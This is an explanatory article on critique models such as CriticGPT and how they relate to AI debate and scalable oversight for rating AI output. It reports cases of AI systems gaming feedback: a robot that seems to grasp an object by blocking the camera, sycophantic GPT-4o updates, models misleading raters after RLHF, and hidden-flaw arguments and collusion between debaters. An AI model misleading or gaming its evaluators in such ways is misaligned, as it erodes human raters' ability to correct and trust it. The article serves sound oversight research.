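# Critique models such as CriticGPT as the part of AI debate that came into use

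## What is a critique model, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that reads another model's answer and writes comments on what is wrong with it. The comments are meant to help a person, usually a paid rater, rate the answer more accurately. The best-known critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI announced in June 2024. It reviewed code written by OpenAI's ChatGPT. Critique models are closely related to an older proposal, AI debate, in which two models argue against each other before a human judge. Both proposals address a weakness in how companies train assistants such as ChatGPT.

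### Training on human judgements

That training relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors and first fine-tuned a language model, GPT-3, on example answers that these people wrote. The feedback proper then ran as follows:

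1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. Raters compare the answers and mark which they prefer. (The sources also call raters labelers, contractors or trainers.)
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences.
4. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model gives each a score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

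The last step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of human raters. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF remains a standard stage of training, though a recent textbook chapter from Manning presents it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks with a clear signal of correctness.

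None of the four steps measures whether an answer is correct. The reward model learns what raters prefer, and the assistant learns what the reward model scores highly. If raters regularly miss some kind of flaw, answers with it score as high as answers without it. If the flaw also makes an answer look better, as an invented but confident detail can, the flawed answer scores higher, and training pushes the assistant towards giving such answers.

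OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluator to judge. A critic is meant to help a person judge code in much the same way.

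In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The clicks came from ordinary users rather than paid raters looking for errors, so the episode is evidence for the general mechanism but little evidence of how often trained raters are fooled.

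That narrower question is in dispute. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that on a reading-comprehension task human evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after RLHF with one reward model, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code, and their paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes serious faults. The training software cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of examples the model could not have worked out the right answer, and the reward model did not receive the story. When they repaired the set-up for one of the two reward models and used a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. It seems fair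 to accept that this incentive exists without relying on the 2024 paper's percentages.

The incentive matters more as assistants improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of CriticGPT, explains that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to spot. Hiring more careful raters helps only while some people can still see the mistakes unaided.

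### Scalable oversight and the debate game

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people judge AI output they could not judge well on their own. Trębacz, who worked on CriticGPT, applied the idea to programming in a talk on code review, saying that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

Debate is one of the earliest detailed proposals of this kind. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start from the case where an answer has a flaw too subtle for a human to detect, and propose to train models on a game with these rules:

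1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may agree.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model won.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each model tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of passports, because each model has an incentive to raise whatever weakens the other's case.

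The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. They also argue on theoretical grounds that longer debates let a limited judge settle harder questions.

### What a critic reads and writes

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper on CriticGPT, defines a critic as a model that takes a question and an answer as input and outputs a critique, a text that points out errors in the answer. Each CriticGPT critique quotes passages from the answer and follows each one with a comment on what is wrong there. In the version that the paper mostly reports, a critique quoted four passages on average.

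The critic writes a single critique and has no opponent. The rater reads the critique, decides which comments to accept, and gives the rating. Any capable chat model can act as a critic when prompted, but OpenAI trained CriticGPT specifically for the job, using RLHF mostly on code into which raters had deliberately inserted bugs.

### An example: the "/safedir" function

The example in OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT was originally a programming task for people. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 participants a set of short programming tasks. An AI assistant was available to 33 participants, and the other 14 worked without one. One task was to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir".

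Perry and colleagues counted a solution as secure only if it stopped two tricks. One uses the symbol "..", which means "go up one folder", and the other uses symlinks, which are folder entries that point to a file somewhere else. Of the participants with the assistant, 12% wrote a secure solution, against 29% of those without. The groups were small, and the gap in overall security for this task was not significant once the researchers controlled for experience. The assistant's code is more informative than the gap, because it frequently checked only whether the path started with "/safedir". One participant asked for the restriction, received that check, and accepted it. A rater who skims such code can make the same mistake.

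GPT-4's answer to the task, which CriticGPT reviewed, contains a slightly better form of the check. With shorter names and the error handling left out, it comes to this:

```python
full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
return open(full_path, "r")
```

The first line converts the path to an absolute path and resolves any "..". The second tests whether the result begins with the characters "/safedir". Four example paths show where this check works and where it fails.

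| Path requested | After the first line | Begins with "/safedir"? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | /safedir/notes.txt | yes | opens, correctly |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | no | refuses, correctly |
| /safedir_old/secret.txt | /safedir_old/secret.txt | yes | opens a file outside the folder |
| /safedir/link, a symlink to /etc/passwd | /safedir/link | yes | opens a file outside the folder |

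The third row shows the bug. "/safedir_old" is a different folder from "/safedir", but its name begins with the same eight characters, and the check compares only characters. The code looks careful, and it passes the tests that a hurried reader would think of.

CriticGPT's comment on the line with the test correctly calls the use of startswith() insecure and explains why: "Users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly." It recommends the Python function os.path.commonpath, which compares paths folder by folder. The only part that "/safedir_old/secret.txt" and "/safedir" share is "/", so a check using this function would refuse the file. The symlink in the last row would still get through, because commonpath also compares only the text of the paths; a programmer would have to resolve the link first. The suggested fix is therefore weaker than the diagnosis, but the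 diagnosis is what a rater needs to mark the answer down.

Another comment in the same critique is about the line that opens the file. It claims that read-only mode, the "r" in the code, does not allow for users who might want to write to the file, and that opening files "without a specific mode" could create vulnerabilities. The task did not mention writing, and the code does specify a mode, read-only, which is the more cautious choice. McAleese and colleagues note under the sample that CriticGPT caught a security vulnerability but overstated the severity of other issues.

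### Nitpicks, hallucinated bugs, precision and recall

A nitpick is a true complaint too minor to be useful, such as the complaint that the function cannot write to files. A hallucinated bug is a reported flaw that does not exist, and the remark about a missing mode comes close to being one. A single comment can evidently contain both. OpenAI's raters judged separately whether a critique contained at least one nitpick and at least one "fake problem", each on a seven-point scale from no to yes. They agreed less on such questions than on whether a critique had caught a particular bug described to them beforehand.

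Hallucinated bugs can be hard to recognise. In another published sample, CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program written by one of Perry's participants. McAleese and colleagues state that at least one of its comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. One comment is that the program discards the authentication tag, the piece of data that shows whether anyone has altered the message. This is a real weakness under Perry and colleagues' grading. Another is that the program imports its encryption library under a name other than the library's recommended one. This comment is more likely to be the hallucinated one, but a rater would have to know the library, or look it up, to be sure.

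Precision and recall measure how reliable a critic is. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. If an answer has four real flaws and a critique lists five problems, three of them real, the critique's precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4. Strictly speaking, nitpicks don't lower precision because they are true, so the form needs a separate question about them.

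McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinations. In RLHF, a rater may score insecure code highly because the critic missed the flaw in the "/safedir" test, or mark down sound code because the critic invented a flaw. OpenAI reports that raters do sometimes make mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between catching bugs and avoiding nitpicks and hallucinations would be best for training.

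### From debate to critique

A critique resembles a single move in a debate, because a model attacks an answer and a person reads the attack. Whether even this much came into use depends on what counts as use. In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its rating pipeline. In December 2025 its own researchers, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They describe a later system as deployed, a code reviewer that comments on proposed changes to software. Its readers are mainly the engineers making those changes, not raters producing training data. Which part of debate came into use, in what sense, and why not the whole game?

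## How much of debate does a critique keep?

A critique keeps the first objection of a debate and leaves out everything that would follow. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, observe that an objection can have a hidden flaw of its own, which someone has to point out in turn, and so on. A debate continues this sequence until the judge can decide, so how much a critique loses depends on how many steps the judge needs for that question.

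### A ladder of questions

To compare the stages, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a question q and returns a verdict. H must run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The models that help H may have unlimited computing power. With each extra move in the exchange, H can settle a larger class of questions. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

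| What the judge sees | Formula | In words | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | The judge works out the answer unaided | P |
| An answer | ∃x H(q, x) | There is an answer that the judge accepts on inspection | NP |
| An answer and an objection | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | There is an answer that the judge still accepts after any objection | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| An exchange of polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | The first side has an opening that it can defend, whatever the other side replies | PSPACE |

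P contains the questions that a fast algorithm can answer, and NP contains those for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. PSPACE contains every question that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is whether a player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves. Most theorists expect that these classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

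Ordinary RLHF belongs in the second row because the assistant writes an answer and the rater inspects it. A critique adds an objection, so it belongs in the third row. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues also place it there in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an earlier OpenAI paper on critics. They describe the typical problem at this level as whether there is an answer with no recognisable critique.

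The "/safedir" function fits the third row closely. The function is secure if it refuses every path that leads outside the folder, so x is the code and y is a path someone might request. A rater can't try every path. But given "/safedir_old/secret.txt", the rater can follow the code line by line and see that it opens a file outside the folder.

Irving and colleagues stress that these are only analogies. The formulas assume optimal play, meaning that the objecting side always finds a winning objection if one exists. They also assume that H applies its rule without error. Real critics miss bugs, and real raters misjudge comments. The third row therefore describes what a perfect critic could do for a perfect judge, which is an upper limit on critique rather than a prediction of how CriticGPT performs.

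### When one objection is enough

Saunders and colleagues gave their models several practice tasks, including 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in computer science. The solver gets a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", and must choose values that make every clause true. In one example, the proposed solution sets a and f to false and g to true. The critique cites a single clause, "not g, or f, or a". All three parts are false with those values, so the clause is false and the solution is wrong.

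The judge needs to look up only three values, even if the puzzle has a million clauses. One failed clause makes the whole solution wrong, so the author has no possible reply and a second round of argument would add nothing.

However, a patient judge could have found the failed clause without help by checking the whole list. 3-SAT belongs in the second row of the table, and the critic saves the judge work without extending what the judge could in principle decide. Much of a critic's value to a hurried rater probably comes from saving work in this way.

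### When one objection is not enough

Irving and colleagues use counting primes to show what longer exchanges add. Suppose a model claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024. There are actually 172, including 97 up to 512. A critic that knows this could correctly object that the model's count is wrong for the upper half of the range. But a judge who can't count the primes up to 1,024 is hardly better able to count those between 513 and 1,024. An incompetent critic could say just as confidently that the lower half is wrong, and the judge couldn't tell which critic to believe.

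A debate avoids this problem by making the author commit to more detail each round. The author says how many of the claimed 173 primes lie in each half of the range. The opponent picks the half whose count it considers false, the author splits that half again, and the process repeats. The judge only checks that the two counts add up to the previous total. If the author wrongly counted 1,007 as a prime, the dispute runs as follows.

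| Halvings so far | Range in dispute | Author's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 769–1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 4 | 961–1,024 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 993–1,008 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1,005–1,008 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,007 | 1 | 0 |

After ten halvings only 1,007 is left, and the judge can check that it equals 19 × 53. An author who lies about the total must also lie about one of the halves at every stage, so the opponent always has a false half to challenge. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰ the same procedure takes about a hundred halvings, while a direct count would cover more numbers than any computer could check.

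The judge sees only one of the lines of argument that the two sides could have pursued. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur judging two Go professionals by watching them play one game. The game is good evidence only because each player would have exploited the other's mistakes. In the prime example, "the upper half is wrong" is only the first move in the debate.

A single critique would have been enough here if the author had published the full list of its 173 supposed primes, because the critic could then have pointed to 1,007. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves general versions of both methods. If the author writes out every step of a computation, the opponent gives the location of one mistake and the judge checks only that location. Otherwise, the two sides repeatedly halve the computation until a single step remains.

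*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read on the first route. For a computation built from m elementary logic gates, log₂(m) + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a million gates. These give the address of the disputed gate, the value that the author claimed for it, and its two inputs. The paper also proves that a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every question that debate can efficiently decide. In the harder cases, the two sides first hold a full debate. The author then writes out how the judge should evaluate it, and the opponent points to one bad step. This decisive last move looks like a critique, but it depends on the moves before it. The result counts only what the judge reads, and its proofs assume debaters with unlimited ability.

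This helps explain why code was a promising subject for critics. A program sets out its instructions in full, so a critic can often quote the faulty line, as CriticGPT did with the startswith() test. But a program's text doesn't contain the reasons for believing it correct. McAleese and colleagues also acknowledge that real bugs can spread over many lines and may be hard to localise or explain, and that they did not investigate this case. Such bugs are more like the prime count than 3-SAT.

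### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The prime example makes this claim look safer than it is, because the honest opponent in it always knows which half is false. Later theorists identified a situation, called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the opponent doesn't know where the mistake is. A dishonest debater produces a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the mistake without an enormous search. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate describes this as the dishonest side writing in polynomial time an argument that would take the honest side exponential time to refute.

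*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example when this happens. An AI agent doing social science claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 relevant papers are sound and support it. Suppose the agent lists 66 supporting papers. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 don't belong on the list. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random will find a false entry about a quarter of the time. If the agent lists only 50 papers, a single false entry is enough to overturn the majority, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

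Li and colleagues solve the second case by changing the rules. The opponent may win by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the evidence, without finding any particular error. If the conclusion is robust, the opponent instead picks one piece of evidence, and the debate continues about that. Li and colleagues prove that under these rules honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. This improves on the guarantee in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but is still restricted to the same class of problems. A true claim whose only support is a bare majority can't win under these rules, and they also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do better.

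So the claim about lying holds for some kinds of argument and fails for others, roughly as Irving and colleagues expected when they called it an empirical question. Critique has the same difficulty, since a critic that can't locate a mistake has nothing to quote. It can use part of the remedy by commenting that "this conclusion would change if one of the 50 papers were wrong", which a rater can verify by arithmetic. The other part needs more than the single round a critique gets, because whether a particular paper is sound is itself a complicated question, which the author has to break down again. If the opponent has a one-in-four chance of picking a false part in each round, the chance of doing so three times in a row is about one in 64, and the two sides have to repeat the whole debate many times to make detection likely.

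### What goes missing with the opponent

The most obvious loss is the author's reply. Given a turn, an author model could easily answer the poor comment in the "/safedir" critique, which faults the read-only mode, "r". It could reply that nobody asked for the ability to write files, and challenge the critic to name a path that the "r" makes dangerous. No such path exists, so the critic would have to withdraw the comment.

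The same author would do worse against the comment about startswith(). It could reply, correctly, that the code resolves ".." before the test. The critic would then give the path "/safedir_old/secret.txt", and the author would have no answer. The debaters would thus do their job of separating the real flaw from the invented one in two short exchanges.

Without the exchanges, the rater has to do this work. In the "/safedir" case, that means rereading the task and noticing the "r", which takes a minute. Checking the comments on the encryption program would mean looking up an unfamiliar library. The burden grows if a critic objects to everything. Saunders and colleagues forced their model to write a critique even when the answer was perfect, and used a separate score to indicate whether the critique was worth reading.

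A right of reply can also mislead judges. The remark about ".." is accurate but irrelevant, and a tired rater might accept it as a defence of insecure code. Experiments with judges are needed to find out whether replies help them on balance.

Critique models also drop debate's zero-sum reward, under which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, and decided against it because the two could collude on a consistent but false story. CriticGPT's reward came from a model trained to predict how raters would rank its critiques. That reward did not depend on ChatGPT receiving a bad rating, and ChatGPT was not penalized during the critic's training. The critic therefore has no direct incentive to expose the answer's author, and it probes only as much as the raters' preferences encourage. But it also has no reason to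 attack a sound answer if raters reliably mark down false complaints.

Debate also treats the two sides alike, since both state an answer and both can be attacked. A critic can recommend something without having to defend it. CriticGPT advised using os.path.commonpath, which still lets the symlink through, and nobody answered that advice. Debate is also designed for sides of equal strength. Irving and colleagues worry that a debater much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent can't refute, and they propose having one model play both sides to prevent this. Saunders and colleagues came close to that by training a single model to write both answers and critiques. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pre-trained model, but McAleese and colleagues gave CriticGPT less further training than ChatGPT had received, and their method doesn't ensure that the critic improves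 when the author does.

### Debate or recursive reward modelling?

Given these losses, critique may not be a fragment of debate. McAleese and colleagues instead present it as "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling, in which people first train a model on a task they can evaluate, such as pointing out bugs. That model then helps them evaluate a harder task, such as writing code, and a model trained on the harder task can help with one that is harder still. The scheme relies on the help being easier to evaluate than the original work. This is true of bugs, since confirming a reported bug usually takes less effort than finding it.

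Under this plan, the next step after a critic is another model that helps people judge the critiques. McAleese and colleagues write that they don't know when that step would become appropriate, or whether critique can be used effectively for recursive reward modelling. They add that a single step of critique may be substantially weaker than debate, or than consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent.

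Saunders and colleagues are less definite about which method critiques come from. They cite debate and recursive reward modelling together with amplification, in which a person breaks a question into smaller ones for a model to answer, and describe all three as versions of the idea that AI can help people evaluate AI. The ladder doesn't settle the question either, because they put two-step debate and two-step recursive reward modelling on the same level.

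Two-step debate and two-step recursive reward modelling give the person different jobs. In the simple two-step debate that Saunders and colleagues describe, a model answers, a model writes a critique, and the person judges only the critique. If the critique isn't helpful, the answer counts as good. In two-step recursive reward modelling, the person judges critiques to train the critic, then rates answers with the critic's help.

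If CriticGPT had made only the bad comment about the "r", the code would pass under the two-step debate rule, because the one objection to it failed. A rater judging the code itself could dismiss the comment and still notice the problem with startswith(). Saunders and colleagues argue that, in practice, debate needs a dependable model of which critiques are helpful, whereas a person who reads several critiques can benefit while the critic is still unreliable. CriticGPT's intended use follows the recursive pattern, because it ends with a rating of the answer itself.

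Critique's origin in debate also explains why the help takes the form of an objection rather than a summary or a second opinion, and it shows which questions one objection can't settle. Some debate schemes work very much like critique. In the one from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper, once training is over, people trust the first model's answer unless the second model points out a flaw. No human judge takes part, so the second model is hard to distinguish from an automatic critic.

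The two ancestries also suggest different next steps. Debate would let the author reply to the critique, and the author would be rewarded if its code passed. Recursive reward modelling would add a second critic to critique the first. That critic could write the same sentence about the "r" as the author, but it would be rewarded for helping the rater. Either addition would be a third step on the ladder. People use the terms loosely here. Li and colleagues, for example, use "debate-like" for a method of training models on mathematics in which one model critiques a proof and another critiques the critique.

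"Fragment of debate" therefore reasonably describes where a critique sits in an argument, but it is misleading about how OpenAI trained CriticGPT. The training still had an adversarial element. The raters who planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT had access to a critic, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also replaced the critic with a newer one twice during the work, so raters who had first tried to get bugs past ChatGPT later tried to get them past an early CriticGPT.

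The critic's opponents were people paid to produce training examples, and no model earned a reward for getting flawed code past it. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle bugs, mainly because the bugs that people invent differ from the mistakes that models make. Training such a model against a critic that is still learning would restore much of the contest that critique left out.

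## What did the first critique models show in 2022?

Two years before CriticGPT, which critiques code, OpenAI tested models that critiqued summaries. In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues reported that raters who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters who didn't. They also found that their models were better at recognizing bad summaries than at explaining what was wrong with them.

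### One model for five tasks

The main task was topic-based summarisation, in which the model reads a passage and summarises what it says about one topic. Raters wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 passages, which came from short stories, Wikipedia and web articles. They usually included a topic that the passage didn't cover, for which the right response was "No answer".

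One example shows the five main tasks that Saunders and colleagues taught their model. The passage was a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft, and the question was about the story's setting.

| Task | Output in the example |
|---|---|
| Answer the question | The story is set in a medieval kingdom |
| Say whether the answer has a flaw | Yes |
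| Critique the answer | It should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Say whether the critique is helpful | Yes |
| Refine the answer | The story is set in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft |

The model learned all five tasks by imitating people, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Raters first wrote summaries, and a model trained on them produced new ones. The raters then critiqued and improved the model's summaries, and later judged critiques from a retrained model. The summarisation data eventually contained about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of whether a critique was helpful.

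The same model wrote the answers and the critiques, so the critic was no less capable than the author. For the two yes-or-no tasks, Saunders and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as a flaw score for each answer and a helpfulness score for each critique.

The published samples show why a helpfulness score was useful for telling good critiques from bad ones. In one sample, a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights contained the misspelling "principals". All five of the model's distinct critiques were about that word, and none addressed the summary's account of his views. Three gave the correct spelling and scored between 0.58 and 0.73. The other two recommended adding an "l" or an "a" and scored 0.13 and 0.15.

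### Raters with and without critiques

In the main experiment, raters wrote as many different critiques of a summary as they could think of. Each question had three summaries, one written by the model and two by a rater. One of the rater's summaries was honest, and the other was misleading, with a serious flaw that would be hard to notice.

For each summary, one rater worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by helpfulness score. The second rater could click a critique to copy it into their own list and edit it there. Each question needed six raters, who had no time limit and had not seen the passage before.

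| | Without help | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which the rater found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Critiques that the misleading summary's author judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The number of critiques rose by about 50% for all three kinds of summary. Most of the extra critiques were about minor flaws, and the largest group pointed out missing information, but raters also found more major and critical flaws. The time they spent hardly changed.

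Assisted raters edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted raters found, which implies that they wrote only about half as many of their own as unassisted raters did. The model's list seems to have replaced part of their search as well as adding to it.

In an earlier trial, Saunders and colleagues varied how many critiques raters saw. Raters found an average of 0.74 flaws without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. They may also have been slightly faster with four critiques, taking 5.8 minutes instead of 6.3, but with eight they took as long as they did without any.

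### Were raters finding flaws or accepting suggestions?

Lower ratings and more complaints could mean that the model exposed real flaws or that raters accepted whatever criticism it produced.

One of the published samples looks more like the second case. The question was about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury, and a rater working alone gave the model's summary 7 out of 7. An assisted rater gave the summary 5, adopting the complaint that it didn't call the Treasury the government's finance department. The complaint is true but has little to do with the question.

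The misleading summaries helped to tell these explanations apart. The people who wrote them recorded in advance the critique that would expose the planted flaw, and later checked whether the other raters had found it. A suggestible rater might accept many bad complaints, but this would not help the rater find the planted flaw unless the model had pointed it out. The rise from 27% to 45% is therefore good evidence that the critiques contained real information. The margins in the table are one standard error, so the difference is roughly two and a half standard errors. It is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain.

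In one misleading summary, the author had changed a single detail about Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs, writing that it prevented crimes by "the judges" instead of the police. The rater who worked alone complained only about missing information, while the assisted rater adopted a critique that identified the false claim.

The share of valid critiques hardly fell when raters had help, which suggests that help did not make them much less discriminating. But they made more critiques in total, so they also made more invalid ones. Assisted raters found 0.96 valid critiques per summary, against 0.62 without help. Given the percentages in the table, that means about 0.4 invalid critiques per summary with help and 0.2 without. A rater who takes off a point for every complaint would therefore mark good answers down more often with help. The people who judged validity were also raters and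 could make mistakes.

Planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the researchers inserted errors into this reasoning, the models could still reach the right final answer. When the errors were the models' own, they reached it in 1.9% of cases in one test and under 1% in every other. Natural errors may be harder to catch, because a model that could easily see a mistake might not have made it. For the same reason, the 45% figure is weak evidence of how many of a model's own mistakes its critiques would expose.

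### Did larger models make better critics?

As an author model improves, its remaining mistakes are harder to find, so a critic that improves with it could still fall behind. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different capability, each critiquing its own summaries. Raters found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in more than 30% of the strongest model's. Even when a rater had found a flaw, models had more trouble critiquing the stronger models' summaries.

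Larger models nevertheless wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often, because their ability to critique improved enough to outweigh the greater difficulty. This was encouraging for the plan to have models help people evaluate equally capable models, though even the best model's critiques were much less helpful than human ones.

Saunders and colleagues were cautious about the trend. Their training data contained more critiques of the larger models' answers, although they expected this to matter little. The trend was also less consistent on four artificial tasks, including addition and 3-SAT puzzles. They didn't know whether it would hold if both the answer-writing and the critiquing were trained with reinforcement learning, and they saw no strong reason to consider it fundamental.

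They also tested whether critiques helped a model to improve its own summaries. Only large models benefited. But a large model could also improve a summary when simply asked for a better one, and critiques worked better only if the model wrote several and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. When the model also got several attempts at the simpler method, that method seemed to do at least as well. In one sample, a summary of a cricket tournament didn't name the winner. The model's best critique was that the summary should name the winner, and the revision added that Sri Lanka had won, but the revision made without a critique was identical.

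### Can a model explain why an answer is bad?

A critic is only useful to a rater if it can put flaws into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model: generating answers, discriminating between good and bad ones, and critiquing them. They put all three on one scale by measuring the quality of the answers that each ability would deliver:

1. For generation, they take one answer from the model and measure its quality.
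2. For discrimination, the model writes two answers to the same question. They keep the one with the lower flaw score and measure its quality.
3. For critique, the model again writes two answers, and then a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. They keep the answer with the less damaging critique and measure its quality.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and makes two independent attempts at each. Both answers are right in 36% of pairs, both are wrong in 16%, and exactly one is right in 48%. How an answer is selected matters only for these mixed pairs.

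| How the answer is chosen | Mixed pairs decided correctly | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| At random (generation) | 1/2 | 60% |
| By critique | 2/3 | 68% |
| By flaw score (discrimination) | 3/4 | 72% |
| Perfectly | All | 84% |

The generator-discriminator gap is 12 percentage points here, so the model can to some extent tell when its own answers are bad. The generator-critique gap, which measures how much reading the critiques helps a person choose better answers, is 8 points. The remaining 4 points are the critique-discriminator gap, which represents bad answers that the flaw score detects but the critiques don't explain.

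In the experiments, discrimination and critique both beat random choice, except when a model couldn't do the task at all. On summaries, discrimination also beat critique, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. On the artificial tasks, discrimination was better for 3-SAT, but critique was better for addition and a set of reading-comprehension questions.

Saunders and colleagues suspect that critique did better on those tasks because it had an unfair advantage. A checker with access to the truth discarded every invalid critique, while nothing corrected the flaw score. On the summaries, a person checked the critiques, which was a similar advantage, yet critique did worse than the flaw score. Letting the person read eight critiques per answer improved the selection, but it still seemed to be worse than selection by the flaw score.

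OpenAI's 2022 announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, concludes that the models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". Saunders and colleagues draw the same conclusion in the paper's list of contributions, but in the abstract they write only that models may have such knowledge. The cautious version seems better supported, because they also note that the discriminator might recognise a particular rater's style and predict a flaw because that rater's answers tend to be flawed. Its score would then be informative without being based on any specific flaw that the critic could explain.

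More recent models may be better at recognising bad answers. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models imitate writing from the past, gave models their own poor answers as options in a multiple-choice test. All the reasoning models rejected them. The paper suggests that reasoning models may have become better at judging answers relative to producing them, or that historical imitation is unusually easy to criticise. The test didn't ask models to explain their choices, so it doesn't measure the gap between discrimination and critique. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained their own discriminators to detect planted bugs in code.

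### Why not train on the flaw score?

Even if the flaw score picks better answers than critiques do, developers who used it alone as the training signal could miss flaws that raters miss, because the score comes from human judgements. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet. Raters would mark code containing it as sound, and a discriminator trained on their judgements would learn to do the same. A critic could still describe the vulnerability, and a rater who read the description could confirm it.

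This argument applies to flaws that raters miss consistently. On the summaries, raters' mistakes may have been mostly occasional carelessness, which tends to average out over many examples. Saunders and colleagues found that the flaw score did better there than critiques in a small test of two-step debate, which counts an answer as good if the critique of it is unhelpful. The task was to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. The model wrote several critiques of each summary, and the highest helpfulness score among them counted as the evidence against it. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques but levelled off below the flaw score's accuracy.

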